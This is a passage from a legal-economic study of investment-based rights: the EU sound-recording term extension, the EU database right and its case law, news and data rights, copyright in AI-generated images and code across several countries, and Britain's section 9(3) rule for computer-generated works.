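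The extension could not encourage anyone to make recordings that already existed. The industry argued that income from old records pays for new artists. Barnett makes a similar argument about the American extension of 1998. He thinks it gave distributors more of their own money to invest, and he cites a report that labels' back catalogues returned 7 to 20% a year in cash. Having their own money would matter if banks were unwilling to lend on something as unpredictable as a new band. But a label with more cash has no more reason than before to spend it on that band, and could pay it to shareholders instead.

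Many supporters of the extension were more concerned about elderly musicians than about investment. Producers now have to put 20% of their sales revenue from the extra years into a fund for session players who had received only a single fee. If the aim was to help these musicians, the extension was an expensive way to do it, since record buyers spend £1 for every 20p that reaches the session players.

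The neglect argument is somewhat stronger for old recordings than for old novels. A company that makes a new audiobook gets a copyright in its reading, whereas a company that cleans up a tape from 1960 gets no new right in the sounds it copies. But cleaning up a tape costs far less than hiring an orchestra, so the company has less to recover. Written Description agrees with Buccafusco and Heald that people who want longer terms should have to prove that works suffer without them.

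The EU did attach one condition that fits the dissemination argument well. If a producer does not keep a recording on sale after 50 years, the performer can take back the rights. Unreleased recordings still lose protection after 50 years. In Europe in late 2012, Sony issued about 100 copies of a set of Bob Dylan's unreleased 1962 recordings, subtitled "The Copyright Extension Collection".

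## What Europe's database right shows about protecting investment

Old novels and recordings can show what happens when a right expires. To learn whether a right leads to new material, one would compare two similar economies, only one of which has the right. Databases nearly allow that comparison. After *Feist*, the case about the Kansas telephone directory, American copyright did not cover uncreative collections of facts. In 1996 the European Union gave people who invest in such collections a separate right.

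### Fifteen years for collecting facts

The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) opens with the familiar argument that a database takes a great deal of money and labour to make but can be copied at a fraction of the cost. Europe was investing much less in databases than its largest competitors, and the legislators predicted that this would not change without uniform legal protection. Like Ginsburg, they worried that rivals would copy a database's contents and rearrange them, which computers were making easier.

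The Directive provides two kinds of protection. Copyright covers a creative selection or arrangement of the contents. A separate sui generis ("of its own kind") right, created for subject matter that copyright does not cover, protects the contents themselves if the maker has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting them. The investment can be money, time or effort. The right belongs to whoever takes the initiative and the risk, so a subcontractor does not get it.

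A database's maker can stop others from transferring all or a substantial part of its contents to another medium or making them available to the public. Lawful users may take insubstantial parts, and no contract can remove that freedom. But repeatedly and systematically taking small parts can infringe the maker's right if it unreasonably harms the maker's interests.

The compiler who spent a year walking the streets to list 500 restaurants would probably qualify for the right. A rival could not reprint her list, but he could walk the same streets and compile his own. If she published it in 2026, her right would expire at the end of 2041. If she visited all 500 restaurants again and published a corrected edition in 2030, that edition would be protected until the end of 2045. Even a thorough check that leaves most entries unchanged may count as a new investment. Critics quoted in the European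 Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) object that a constantly updated database could be protected forever. The 2026 edition would become free to copy in 2042, but few people would want 16-year-old restaurant telephone numbers, and if the database is online, there may be no old edition left to copy.

Hugenholtz complained that rights in recordings and broadcasts have no investment threshold. The database right has one, although national courts have set it low. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an investment of €4,000 as substantial.

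### Runners, riders and fixtures

The most important limit on the right came from a dispute about betting. The British Horseracing Board organised the country's racing and spent about £4 million a year assembling a database of races and thoroughbred horses. In *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*, the Board sued the bookmaker William Hill for listing runners on its betting website. William Hill had taken the information from newspapers and a subscription service that got it from the Board. A company that licensed English and Scottish football fixtures abroad brought similar claims against pools companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece.

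The Court of Justice of the European Communities decided all four cases on the same day. According to its press release, *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents of a football* (2004), investment in "obtaining" contents means the cost of finding and collecting existing materials, not the cost of creating them. A football league spends nothing on finding out when two clubs will play each other, because it sets the date itself. The Board likewise decided when each race would take place and which horses would run. It checked the identities of owners, horses and jockeys before listing them, but the Court treated those checks as part of creating the lists.

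An organisation that creates its own data can still qualify for the database right if it proves a separate substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting them. Nobody disputed that the Board had a right in its database as a whole. The Board lost because William Hill had taken only a tiny part, and that part had required no separate investment.

When the case returned to England, the Board argued that owners' decisions to run their horses were independent facts that it had gathered. 5RB's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd*, a case report from a barristers' chambers, records that the Court of Appeal disagreed because only the Board could issue an official list of runners, and its stamp made the list something new.

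Lawyers call such lists spin-offs, because they are by-products of another business. A league has to schedule its matches to play them, so it would draw up the list even without a right in it. Anyone can find out where the restaurants are and compile a competing list, even if the first list is protected. Next season's fixtures are available only from the league, so a right in the fixture list would give it a monopoly over the information. The European Commission gives both reasons in defence of the ruling, and observes that leagues have kept producing fixtures without the right. The Court said little about economics. The law professor James Boyle (2008), in *The Public Domain*, calls its analysis "merely semantic and definitional", although he welcomed the result.

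The British Horseracing Board had wanted the data to help pay for racing. In *BHB disappointed by Court of Appeal judgement*, it linked its defeat to the sport's future funding and asked why its substantial investment had no protection. Sports promoters had made much the same argument to the Gregory Committee in the 1950s. More income might well have improved racing, but the Directive was meant to produce more databases, and racecourses can also sell tickets and television rights.

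The distinction between creating data and obtaining it works less well for a firm whose main product is data it creates. Suppose a company pays tasters £100,000 to mark 10,000 wines out of 100, then sells the list. The marks did not exist until the tasters gave them, so a court might well treat the £100,000 as the cost of creating data, even though the company has no other business to cover that cost.

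Measurements and records of events are also hard to classify. An English court held that a company that paid people to record goals and fouls during football matches had obtained existing facts, so it had a right in the live match data. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a motorway operator had a right in its toll data, although the data look very much like a by-product of running a motorway.

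### A search engine for jobs

In 2021 the Court added a second limit, on what counts as infringement. CV-Online ran a Latvian website of job adverts. According to SCL's *CJEU* (2021), a company called Melons had a search engine that covered several such sites and linked users to them. The European Court of Justice's *CV-Online Latvia* (2021) held that the right could cover copying and indexing a substantial part of the database. But CV-Online could forbid this only if it threatened CV-Online's chance of recovering its investment through the normal operation of the database. The Latvian court had to decide whether it did.

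Suppose employers pay a jobs website £50 for each advert. A search engine that sends the site more applicants may make those adverts worth more, so it doesn't discourage investment in the database. But a rival that copies the adverts in full and charges employers £30 to appear on its own site gives people a reason to invest less, because it threatens the income that paid for the database.

In 2013 the Court had ruled against a search engine that combined results from second-hand car websites, because it came close to being a parasitic competitor. Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis right’s infringement* treats the 2021 ruling as redefining the right. The 2021 test fits the incentive argument much better than the Kraftwerk ruling, under which a record producer can object to a recognisable two-second sample without showing that it lost any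 sales. But the test creates uncertainty, because a search engine cannot inspect a database maker's accounts and so may not know whether it is infringing until the maker sues.

### Counting databases

Boyle calls the difference between Europe and the United States a natural experiment. If the database right worked, European database production should have sped up after 1996, and the American industry, which had no such right, should have fallen behind.

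The Commission's first evaluation, published in 2005, relied on the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial listing, because makers do not register their databases and there is no official count. The table's figures for 1998 to 2004 come from Copyright Evidence's *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, and those for 2013 come from the European Commission. The first two ratios come from Boyle, who quotes the 2005 evaluation.

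| Year | European databases listed | Comparison with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | | Nearly 1 European database to 2 American |
| 1998 | 3,092 | |
| 2001 | 4,085 | |
| 2004 | 3,095 | 1 to 3 |
| 2013 | 4,684 | 1 to 3.1 (14,604 American databases) |

The number of European databases rose by about a third while member states were introducing the right, then fell back to within three of its starting level. If Europe had kept its 1996 ratio to the United States, it would have had roughly 4,600 databases in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on production. It reached the same conclusion in its 2018 evaluation, but cautioned that the evidence was limited. European numbers rose sharply between 2004 and 2008 and fell again after 2011, but their ratio to American production was fairly stable.

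These figures are crude because they count a medical database that took ten years to build and a short list of addresses as one entry each, and they leave out databases that companies keep for their own use. The United States was far ahead before the right existed, with 56% of commercial CD-ROM titles to Europe's 15% when the Commission drafted its proposal. The collapse of internet companies after 2000 may explain some of the European fall, though it hit American companies too.

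Some European countries already protected databases before the Directive. British compilers could get copyright under the skill-and-labour test, and that copyright lasted much longer than the Directive's 15 years. Some Nordic countries had special rules for catalogues. In Britain, so, the Directive mostly replaced one right in uncreative databases with another. France is a better test of the Directive's effect, because French copyright had required a work to bear the imprint of its author's personality. Boyle reports that the number of French databases showed little net change after the Directive, while the number of companies providing them fell sharply.

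The eligibility rules should, if anything, have inflated Europe's figures. Protection depends on where the maker is based, so an American publisher could get it by producing databases through a European company. That would have raised the European total even if the world had gained no new databases. A large benefit from the right therefore seems unlikely, though a small one is possible, since nobody knows how many databases Europe would have had without the right.

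### How Westlaw kept its customers

American companies found other ways to earn a return. Westlaw, a legal research service, contains thousands of public-domain federal court decisions. Its owner claimed copyright in the order and page numbers of its printed reports, which rivals needed so that lawyers could cite the cases, but lost to a competitor called Hyperlaw in 1998.

Westlaw still had passwords, contracts that limited copying, and commentary it owned or had licensed. It linked the commentary to the cases and flagged decisions that later courts had overruled. Boyle notes that Hyperlaw has since gone out of business. He also thinks a company in Feist's position would often pay for telephone listings it could lawfully copy, because a licence can include a computer-readable file and regular updates.

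A large company can do this more easily than a small one. The compiler of the restaurant list has no library of commentary to sell with it, and if she prints the list, she cannot protect it with a password. The American evidence shows that a database industry can flourish without the right, but some worthwhile databases may still go unmade.

### Why the right survived

European publishers told the Commission in 2005 that the right was crucial to their business. Most companies that answered its survey said the right had brought legal certainty, lowered the cost of protecting databases and created business opportunities. Boyle compares relying on such answers to setting farm policy by asking French farmers how they feel about subsidies. The comparison is a little unfair, because database makers know things about their costs that can't be learned from a directory, but they also had an obvious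 interest in the survey's outcome.

Their best argument was that a contract binds a customer who agrees to it, but not someone who gets the data from that customer or collects them automatically from a website. Many owners told the Commission in 2017, when it was preparing its second evaluation, that they valued the right for this reason. Half of the owners who answered its public consultation thought the right encouraged investment or production. In a separate survey, however, most said that it had not influenced their own decisions to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or checking its contents. Both answers could be honest, because a company may be glad to have the right when somebody copies its database, even if it would have built the database anyway.

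The 2005 evaluation listed four options: repeal the whole Directive, withdraw the database right, amend that right, or change nothing. It admitted that the industry's support for the right was hard to reconcile with the American industry's success, but called that support "a political reality". It also warned that repeal would reopen the argument over how creative a database must be for copyright, and that change would be costly. Commission staff told Boyle that publishers had lobbied intensely, and the Commission left the Directive as it was.

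By 2018 the Commission had a better reason for caution. The 2004 rulings had prevented the right from covering most information that has only one source, and the Commission had found no serious harm to competition. It also valued a single set of rules across the EU and judged that limited reform would be "largely disproportionate".

Repeal might not have freed much data either. In a 2015 case about Ryanair's flight information, the Court of Justice held that the Directive's safeguards for users do not apply to a database that has neither copyright nor the database right, so its owner may impose contract terms that the owner of a protected database could not. This is a reason to extend the safeguards to such databases rather than to keep an exclusive right whose benefits nobody has found.

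### While the news is fresh

American law offers a narrower remedy, which began with a dispute between news agencies. During the First World War, Britain and France barred William Randolph Hearst's International News Service from using their cables to send war news. The agency copied Associated Press reports from bulletin boards and early newspapers in eastern cities, then wired the news to its own customers. Because of the time difference, those further west could print it as early as the Associated Press's members.

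In *International News Service v Associated Press* (1918), the US Supreme Court held that a news agency could not "reap where it has not sown" by selling a competitor's news while it was still fresh. The court accepted that nobody can own the news, and readers remained free to repeat what they read. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that published knowledge is generally "free as the air to common use" and that legislators were better able than judges to design any exception.

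Later courts have kept the claim narrow, and it now exists only under the law of some states. In 1997 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the National Basketball Association against Motorola, which was sending live scores to pagers. The court limited such claims to time-sensitive information that one company gathers at a cost and a direct competitor takes without paying to gather it. The copying must also threaten the existence or quality of the original product. Motorola's partner had paid its own people to follow the games on television and radio, and the pager service did not discourage anyone from staging basketball games.

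This test addresses the economic question more directly than a fixed 15-year term does, because a court has to ask whether copying would stop anyone from collecting the information. It would do little for the restaurant compiler, whose list might sell slowly for several years. Businesses also cannot be sure how a court will answer. The 108th US Congress considered a database bill based on misappropriation but did not pass it.

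### Paying for extracts

For news, the EU chose an exclusive right instead. Article 15 of its 2019 copyright directive lets press publishers control the online use of their publications by companies such as search engines and news aggregators. The right lasts two years from the start of the year after publication, and a publisher need not prove originality or a substantial investment. It does not cover hyperlinks, very short extracts or private, non-commercial use by individuals, and anyone may still use the facts in an article. Publishers must give journalists an appropriate share of the income.

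Earlier national laws had shown how much publishers depend on the companies they want to charge. After Germany created a similar right in 2013, Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that refused to license them for free. Axel Springer, one of the largest, agreed to a free licence when its traffic fell. Spain made payment compulsory in 2014, and Google closed its Spanish news service until 2022. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found that the closure reduced daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8 to 14%. The extracts had evidently been sending readers to the publishers, as Melons's search engine sent applicants to job adverts.

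France was the first country to adopt the 2019 right, and Google again asked publishers for free licences. The French competition authority ordered it to negotiate in 2020, then fined it €500 million in 2021 for breaching that order. Google has since agreed to pay many French publishers. The right gave them something to license, but competition law was needed to make Google negotiate. It is much harder to tell whether the payments have produced any extra reporting, partly because the terms of many agreements are confidential.

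### Data from a tractor

The EU has moved in the opposite direction on data from connected products. A modern tractor records its fuel use, location and engine condition. If the manufacturer could claim the database right in those records, it might stop a farmer from passing them to an independent repairer. The manufacturer already earns money by selling tractors, so its case for an extra incentive is weak. But the German motorway ruling left some doubt about whether it could claim the right.

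The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, gives users of connected products a right to obtain the data and share them with other companies. Article 43 provides that the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product or related service within the Act's scope. A court therefore does not have to decide whether the tractor's sensors obtained the data or generated them. The exclusion does not cover a dataset that a company generates with an AI system on its own servers, unconnected with any such product. A court would still have to decide, as in the horseracing case, whether that company collected the data or created them.

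## Machine-made content under the originality test

Australia has no database right, so a company that compiles facts there has to rely on authors' copyright. In 2002 the Federal Court held that copyright protected the directories of Telstra, the country's largest telephone company, because of the labour and expense behind them, much as a British court would have done under the skill-and-labour test. Telstra later sued another publisher over directories that a computer system had largely assembled, and lost in 2010.

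The law had changed in 2009, when Australia's highest court decided a dispute over television schedules by asking what the authors had expressed, not how hard they had worked. In *Telstra v Phone Directories*, Telstra therefore had to show that its directories had human authors. Many people had checked subscribers' details, sold entries and typed in corrections. But software ordered the entries and laid out the pages by fixed rules, and the appeal judges held that the people who supplied its data had not given the directories their form. One of the judges, Justice Perram, accepted that a person who uses a program to shape a work is still its author, but not a person who leaves the shaping to the program.

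The ruling had little to do with incentives. A rival who copies a directory saves the same amount whether clerks or software arranged it. Telstra had another reason to publish, since advertisers paid for space in the Yellow Pages, but a firm that earned its income by selling data would also have lost its copyright if it had replaced clerks with more efficient software.

### A picture that nobody claimed to have made

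In *Telstra*, many people contributed, but none counted as an author. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, told the US Copyright Office that no human had contributed to "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", an image generated by the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright* recounts that he listed the machine as sole author and himself only as the claimant. When the Office refused to register the image, he conceded that it lacked traditional human authorship and argued that requiring such authorship was unconstitutional.

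In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register the copyright in an image with his AI system listed as the author. The court relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act, because it thought several provisions made sense only for human beings. The length of a copyright normally depends on when the author dies, and machines do not die. Some rights pass to an author's widow, widower or children. An application for registration must give the author's nationality or domicile.

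American law already treats companies as authors, although a company, like a machine, cannot leave a widow. When an employee writes a manual at work, the employer counts as its author, and Thaler argued that he stood in the same position towards his machine. The court replied that Congress had said only that an employer is "considered" the author. The rule moves a copyright from the person who created the work to the person who paid for it, so someone must first have created the work.

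Thaler also warned that the requirement would discourage people from building and using creative machines. The trial judge had rightly said that machines need no incentive, but this missed his point, because the person who pays for the machine may need one. The appeals court answered him better by saying that people can still own what they make with a machine's help, though it left open how much they have to contribute. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author himself, but the court declined to consider this because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office.

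He then asked the Supreme Court whether works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" can have copyright (petition quoted in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*). The government urged the justices not to take the case (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). They turned it down without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place but does not endorse its reasoning.

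None of this explains why authors ought to be human. Kim (2026), in *Brushing The Contour Of Authorship In The Age Of AI*, makes this complaint about American law in general. She prefers a modern version of Locke's theory, based on the connection between a creator and a work, to the personality theories of Kant and Hegel. Such a theory would exclude Thaler's picture as he describes it, but would leave open how close the connection has to be when a person and a machine both contribute.

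### Six hundred and twenty-four prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office had addressed that problem two months before the appeals court ruled, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on whether AI output can be copyrighted. Its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concludes that existing law can resolve the question case by case. Authors do not lose protection by using AI as an aid, but material generated entirely by a machine gets none. For the many cases in between, the Office looks at how far a person controlled the expression. It concluded that prompts alone do not give enough control, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology".

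The best-known test of this position is the case of Jason Allen, whose picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won the digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen entered prompts into the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times. Each time it produced four pictures, and he could ask for variations on one he liked. Once he had an acceptable image, he retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and Allen sued.

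The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares the plaintiff, who used Midjourney, to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector supplies ideas, which copyright does not cover, and the artist turns them into a picture. As evidence that Midjourney did the artist's part, the Office cites the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve pictures of a green ceramic owl-shaped jug, with different shapes, shades and eyes. Midjourney's instructions warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

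The owl example is persuasive for short prompts. The twelve pictures share only the idea of a green owl jug, and their differences did not come from the person who typed the words. A long, exact prompt would keep more of the picture constant. The Office answers that any written description of a complex image leaves out important details, which the machine will fill in. It could not check this against Allen's prompts because he refused to disclose them, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick.

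Allen argued that his 624 attempts showed how much of himself he had put into the picture. But *Feist*, the telephone directory case, had ruled out effort as a ground for copyright, and the Office took the number as a sign that he had not controlled the result. By the same standard, working quickly does not rule out copyright. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* describes a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character that a young Indonesian made in 15 minutes with seven prompts and that is now known to children around the world. The company representing him says that the creators of such characters should share in their success. That may be a good argument about fairness, but he would probably have made the character without the incentive of copyright.

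A stronger argument for Allen is that photographers own pictures that owe a lot to luck. A street photographer does not choose who walks past. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) summarises the argument as being that the Office demands a precision from AI users that it has never asked of photographers. The Office replies that photographers own only what they contributed, such as the pose, the lighting and the angle, and cites a case in which a photographer had no right in his subjects' clothes or the church behind them. This fairly describes how far a photographer's copyright reaches, but it does not quite answer the complaint, because the Office registers the photograph without making the photographer list the parts that were luck.

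The US Copyright Office requires anyone registering a work with more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material to disclaim that material in a brief statement. The registration then covers the rest. The Office told Allen that his Photoshop work showed "new creative authorship" and that he could probably have registered it if he had disclaimed the AI-generated material, but he wanted to register the whole picture. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, up from hundreds a year earlier.

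When people work with machine-made content, copyright usually protects their editing, if it is creative enough, and their selection and arrangement, which the Supreme Court had recognised as a contribution in *Feist*. Kristina Kashtanova made the pictures for a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with Midjourney. The Copyright Office held that the individual pictures had no author, but it registered the text, which Kashtanova had written, and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures. Anyone may therefore copy a single unedited picture from the book, but not reprint its pages.

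Allen's case was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July. Even if he wins, the judge will probably order the Office to reconsider, because the judge is reviewing how the Office reached its decision and cannot simply register the picture.

A newer lawsuit may be harder for the Office. In May 2026 Ankit Sahni sued over a picture he made by giving an AI program his own photograph of a sunset and asking for it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. IP & Media Law Updates argues that his case is stronger than Allen's, because he took the photograph and it is visible in the result, and questions whether he has anything clear to disclaim. He could, however, disclaim the brushwork and keep the rest. The building and the composition are his, but the program placed the brushstrokes, and Van Gogh's style is an idea that anyone can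 use.

### The evidence of a creative process

In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court considered facts much like Allen's and found that the user of an image generator was the author of the picture he had made with it. Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a realistic picture of a young woman, and Liu, a blogger, had put the picture beside a poem with Li's watermark missing. Li had entered well over a hundred words and phrases describing what he did and did not want, set technical parameters, looked at the result and changed his instructions. The court held that these choices reflected his personal judgment and made the picture original. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

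The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office both accepted that the machine drew the lines, but they disagreed about what a user's revisions prove. The Copyright Office took repeated prompting as evidence that the user lacks control and has to wait for an acceptable result. The Beijing court saw a person working towards a picture he had in mind, with a tool that left him less to do by hand than a camera or a brush would. Either description can fit a particular user. Someone who types the same request 600 times is relying on luck, while someone who changes the light, then the pose, then the dress, and gets what he asked for each time, is closer to the photographer in his studio.

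Later Chinese rulings have concentrated on separating claimants who can show how they made an image from those who cannot. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. She had no records of how she had made them and could not reproduce them in Midjourney. In the same year the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had no original records and offered only a reconstruction made afterwards. A court in Changshu, by contrast, protected a picture of a half-heart balloon floating on a river, because the claimant could show his successive prompts and Photoshop edits.

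The demand for records makes the Chinese approach much less generous than *Li v Liu* suggested. It also gives people a reason to produce records. Anyone who expects to sue can easily type 30 unnecessary revisions and save the log, so judges still have to ask whether the changes were creative.

A Prague court faced the same problem of proof in 2023. A man had used the image generator DALL-E to make a picture of hands signing a business contract, and he sued a law firm that had copied it from his website. His only evidence of what he had typed was his own word, and he lost. In February 2026 a local court in Munich refused copyright in three logos that a man had generated with prompts. It accepted that prompting could make someone an author, but only if the person's own creative choices showed in the output, and it found that his did not. This is the same test of the author's own intellectual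 creation that the Court of Justice applies to furniture. Italy reached a similar position by statute in September 2025, when it amended its copyright law to cover works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work.

### Thaler in India

Thaler applied to register the same picture in India, this time naming an AI system called DABUS as the author. India's Copyright Office rejected the application for almost the opposite reason to the American one. According to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, the registrar decided in a ruling reported in August 2026 that the picture had a human author, Thaler.

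Indian law, like the British rule for computer-generated works, provides that the author of such a work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler told the Indian office that he had designed the system and trained it on photographs he had taken and on English sentences and thesaurus entries. The registrar held that DABUS had chosen none of this for itself, and that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work". He also said that AI output can meet the originality requirement. Thaler was refused registration because he would not change the author named on the form, much as Allen was refused because he would not disclaim.

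In its brief against Allen, the US Copyright Office says that an author must both conceive and execute the expression in a work. The Indian registrar required only conception, but it is hard to see what Thaler conceived. He says that nobody typed a prompt and that the machine produced the picture without human intervention. He designed a system that makes pictures, which is different from having a particular picture in mind. The ruling also creates a difficulty for ordinary users of commercial image generators, who type a request but do not design the system or choose its training data. A court that looked for the "mastermind" in those decisions might choose the company that built the system.

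### A heron on a pier

Suppose a designer needs a poster for a seaside jazz festival. She asks an image generator for "a heron playing the saxophone on a pier at dusk, in the style of a 1930s travel poster" and gets a decent picture. Over the next two hours she has the generator revise it 40 times, moving the heron to the left, shortening the pier, replacing the moon with a string of lamps and changing the sea from blue to rust. Finally, she repaints the heron's head and draws the lettering herself in an editing program. A rival festival wants to copy the poster.

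If she had stopped after the first prompt, the rival could probably have copied the picture almost anywhere. She thought of the heron and the saxophone, but those are ideas, and the machine determined how they looked. India is the possible exception, because there she may be the author for having caused the picture to be created, though she would still have to show that it was original.

The approaches treat the 40 revisions differently. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning in Allen's case, the revisions give her no copyright if the machine drew a new picture every time, as Midjourney did in 2022, because she could only accept or reject what it gave her. But the Office says in a footnote that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which can change one part of an image and leave the rest alone. If the machine moved the heron where she said and kept everything else in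 place, the picture shows her decision about the heron's position. The Office moved towards accepting this kind of contribution in January 2025, when it registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese". The image's maker had selected regions of an AI-generated picture and had the machine refill them, about 35 times. The registration covered his selection and arrangement of the generated material.

Hand editing gives her something to own under every approach, provided it amounts to more than removing blemishes.

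| Approach | One prompt | Forty revisions | Repainting and lettering by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, following *Telstra* | No author | An author only if her instructions shaped the picture itself | She owns what she drew |
| US Copyright Office | No protection | None if each round made a new picture; possibly her arrangement if she edited part by part | She owns what she drew, if she disclaims the rest |
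| Chinese courts | Probably too little | Protected if the choices were personal and she kept records | Protected, with better evidence |
| EU test | No creative choice visible | Protected if her creative choices are recognisable in the picture | She owns what she drew, and perhaps the whole composition |
| Indian registrar | She may be the author, but the picture must be original | A better claim to originality | A stronger claim still |

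Most of these results are predictions. The practical difference between them is smaller than it looks in the table. Even where her revisions count, she would own only the choices they express, so the rival could still print its own saxophone-playing heron on a different pier.

### Programs that nobody typed

The originality test also applies to computer programs, which copyright law treats as literary works, and the software industry bases its licences on copyright. Many programmers now describe what they want in plain English and let an AI system write the code, which is known as vibe coding. The copyright scholar Guadamuz (2026) collects estimates of its extent in *AI has no copyright?*. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at about 80%. One estimate for new code in general is around half.

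Guadamuz observes that if AI output has no copyright, as is popularly believed, then software, one of the world's most profitable industries, is passing into the public domain. Either much software is unprotected or the law will have to accommodate it, though he says the law may already have the tools it needs. He also points out that the refusals behind the popular belief, of *Zarya of the Dawn*, Allen's picture and Thaler's, all come from the United States.

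American precedent is unhelpful to vibe coders. In *S.O.S. v Payday* (1989), a woman had told a team of programmers what tasks a payroll program should perform and how it should sort the data, but she wrote none of the code. An appeals court held that she was not an author. A person who gives the same instructions to an AI system seems to be in the same position. Asay therefore argues in *Artificial Code* that much AI-generated software is not eligible for copyright under prevailing American law.

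Lee, in *Vibe Coding Authorship*, thinks courts can avoid this result with the same doctrine that protected the layout of Kashtanova's comic. People who vibe-code often decide how to divide a program into modules, how the modules fit together and what the user sees on the screen, and Lee argues that these choices, if original, make them authors. This seems right for a programmer who plans a system in detail and has a machine fill it in. The argument is much weaker for a program that someone requested in two sentences. The resulting copyright is also thin. Under *Feist*, a rival could copy individual functions that a machine wrote, but not the whole structure.

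The percentages also overstate how much software is unprotected. They include machine-generated code that a programmer then rewrote or had planned line by line, and they cover new code, which companies add to large programs that people wrote earlier. A company can also prevent rivals from copying its code by keeping it secret. A bank's customers, for example, use its website without seeing the programs that run on its servers.

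Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* goes further and argues that AI has made copyright in software irrelevant. A program matters for what it does, which copyright has never covered, and AI systems can now write a replacement that does the same thing with entirely different code. Suppose a machine can write such a replacement for £5,000. Copyright stops rivals from copying the original, but any of them can pay for a replacement and compete anyway, so the right gives the owner a cost advantage of at most £5,000 over each rival. If the original cost £100,000 because the company spent months finding out what its customers needed, copyright in the code does little to protect that spending. Techdirt expects companies to sell support instead, and a promise to take legal responsibility when the program fails.

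That may work for a company with customers, but it doesn't help people who give their software away on conditions. Free software licences let anyone use and change a program, and some require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish its code. As FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains, copyright is part of the legal foundation of free software. If nobody holds copyright in the code, a company can improve it and keep the improvements to itself, and the volunteers who released it can't use copyright to stop it.

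## The British rule for works with no human author

If the jazz festival's designer had stopped after one prompt, her picture of the heron would have had no copyright in most countries, but in Britain she might have owned the copyright. Under section 9(3) of the 1988 Act, when a computer generates a work without a human author, the copyright belongs to whoever arranged for the work's creation. The government proposes to repeal this rule.

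### What section 9(3) provides

The rule covers only literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, so it could apply to the words and tune of the song about rain but not to the recording. *Part I Copyright* defines a work as computer-generated if a computer produces it "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The rule therefore doesn't cover a novel that a novelist types on a laptop. Hansard (1988), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the bill's drafters removed the word "a" before "computer" so that the definition would apply whether one machine or several had done the work.

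The Act normally treats the person who creates a work as its author. When a work has no human author, under section 9(3) the author "shall be taken to be" the person who undertook the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". That person can be a company. Lawyers call this a legal fiction because the law treats someone as the author while accepting that no author exists.

Under section 12 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer generated the work. If someone generates and releases a song in 2026, the words and tune enter the public domain at the end of 2076, and the recording follows 20 years later. If a person had written the same song and died in 2076, the words and tune would stay in copyright until the end of 2146. The deemed author also has no moral rights, so they cannot demand credit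 or object to derogatory treatment of the work.

### An investor's rule among authors' rights

The phrase "arrangements necessary" comes from the law on films and recordings. In the original text of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the subsection just before section 9(3) uses it to identify the author of a sound recording or film. Parliament therefore used the same test to choose the owner of a computer-generated tune as it used for a record. The fixed term and the lack of moral rights also suit an investor, but the right itself is an author's right.

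| | Tune by a human composer | Computer-generated tune | Sound recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | The composer, or the composer's employer | Whoever made the necessary arrangements | Whoever made the necessary arrangements |
| Originality | Required | Required, but it is unclear how a tune could meet the test | Not required |
| Length of protection | Life plus 70 years | 50 years from making | 50 years from making, or 70 from release if that comes within the 50 |
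| Moral rights | Yes | None | None |
| Can the owner stop others from playing it afresh? | Yes | Yes | No |

The difference in the last row has a large practical effect. If section 9(3) protects a machine-made tune, other musicians need permission to record it even if they pay for their own recording session. Someone who spent a minute typing a prompt would therefore have a broader right than a record company that hired an orchestra to play Beethoven.

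The lobbyists behind the rule had asked for something narrower, a related right like the one in recordings and films. According to *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), which draws on archival research, they feared that the Copyright Act 1956 protected computer output only when a person had directly controlled its conception and execution. A related right would not have required originality, and Parliament would have avoided most of the trouble that followed.

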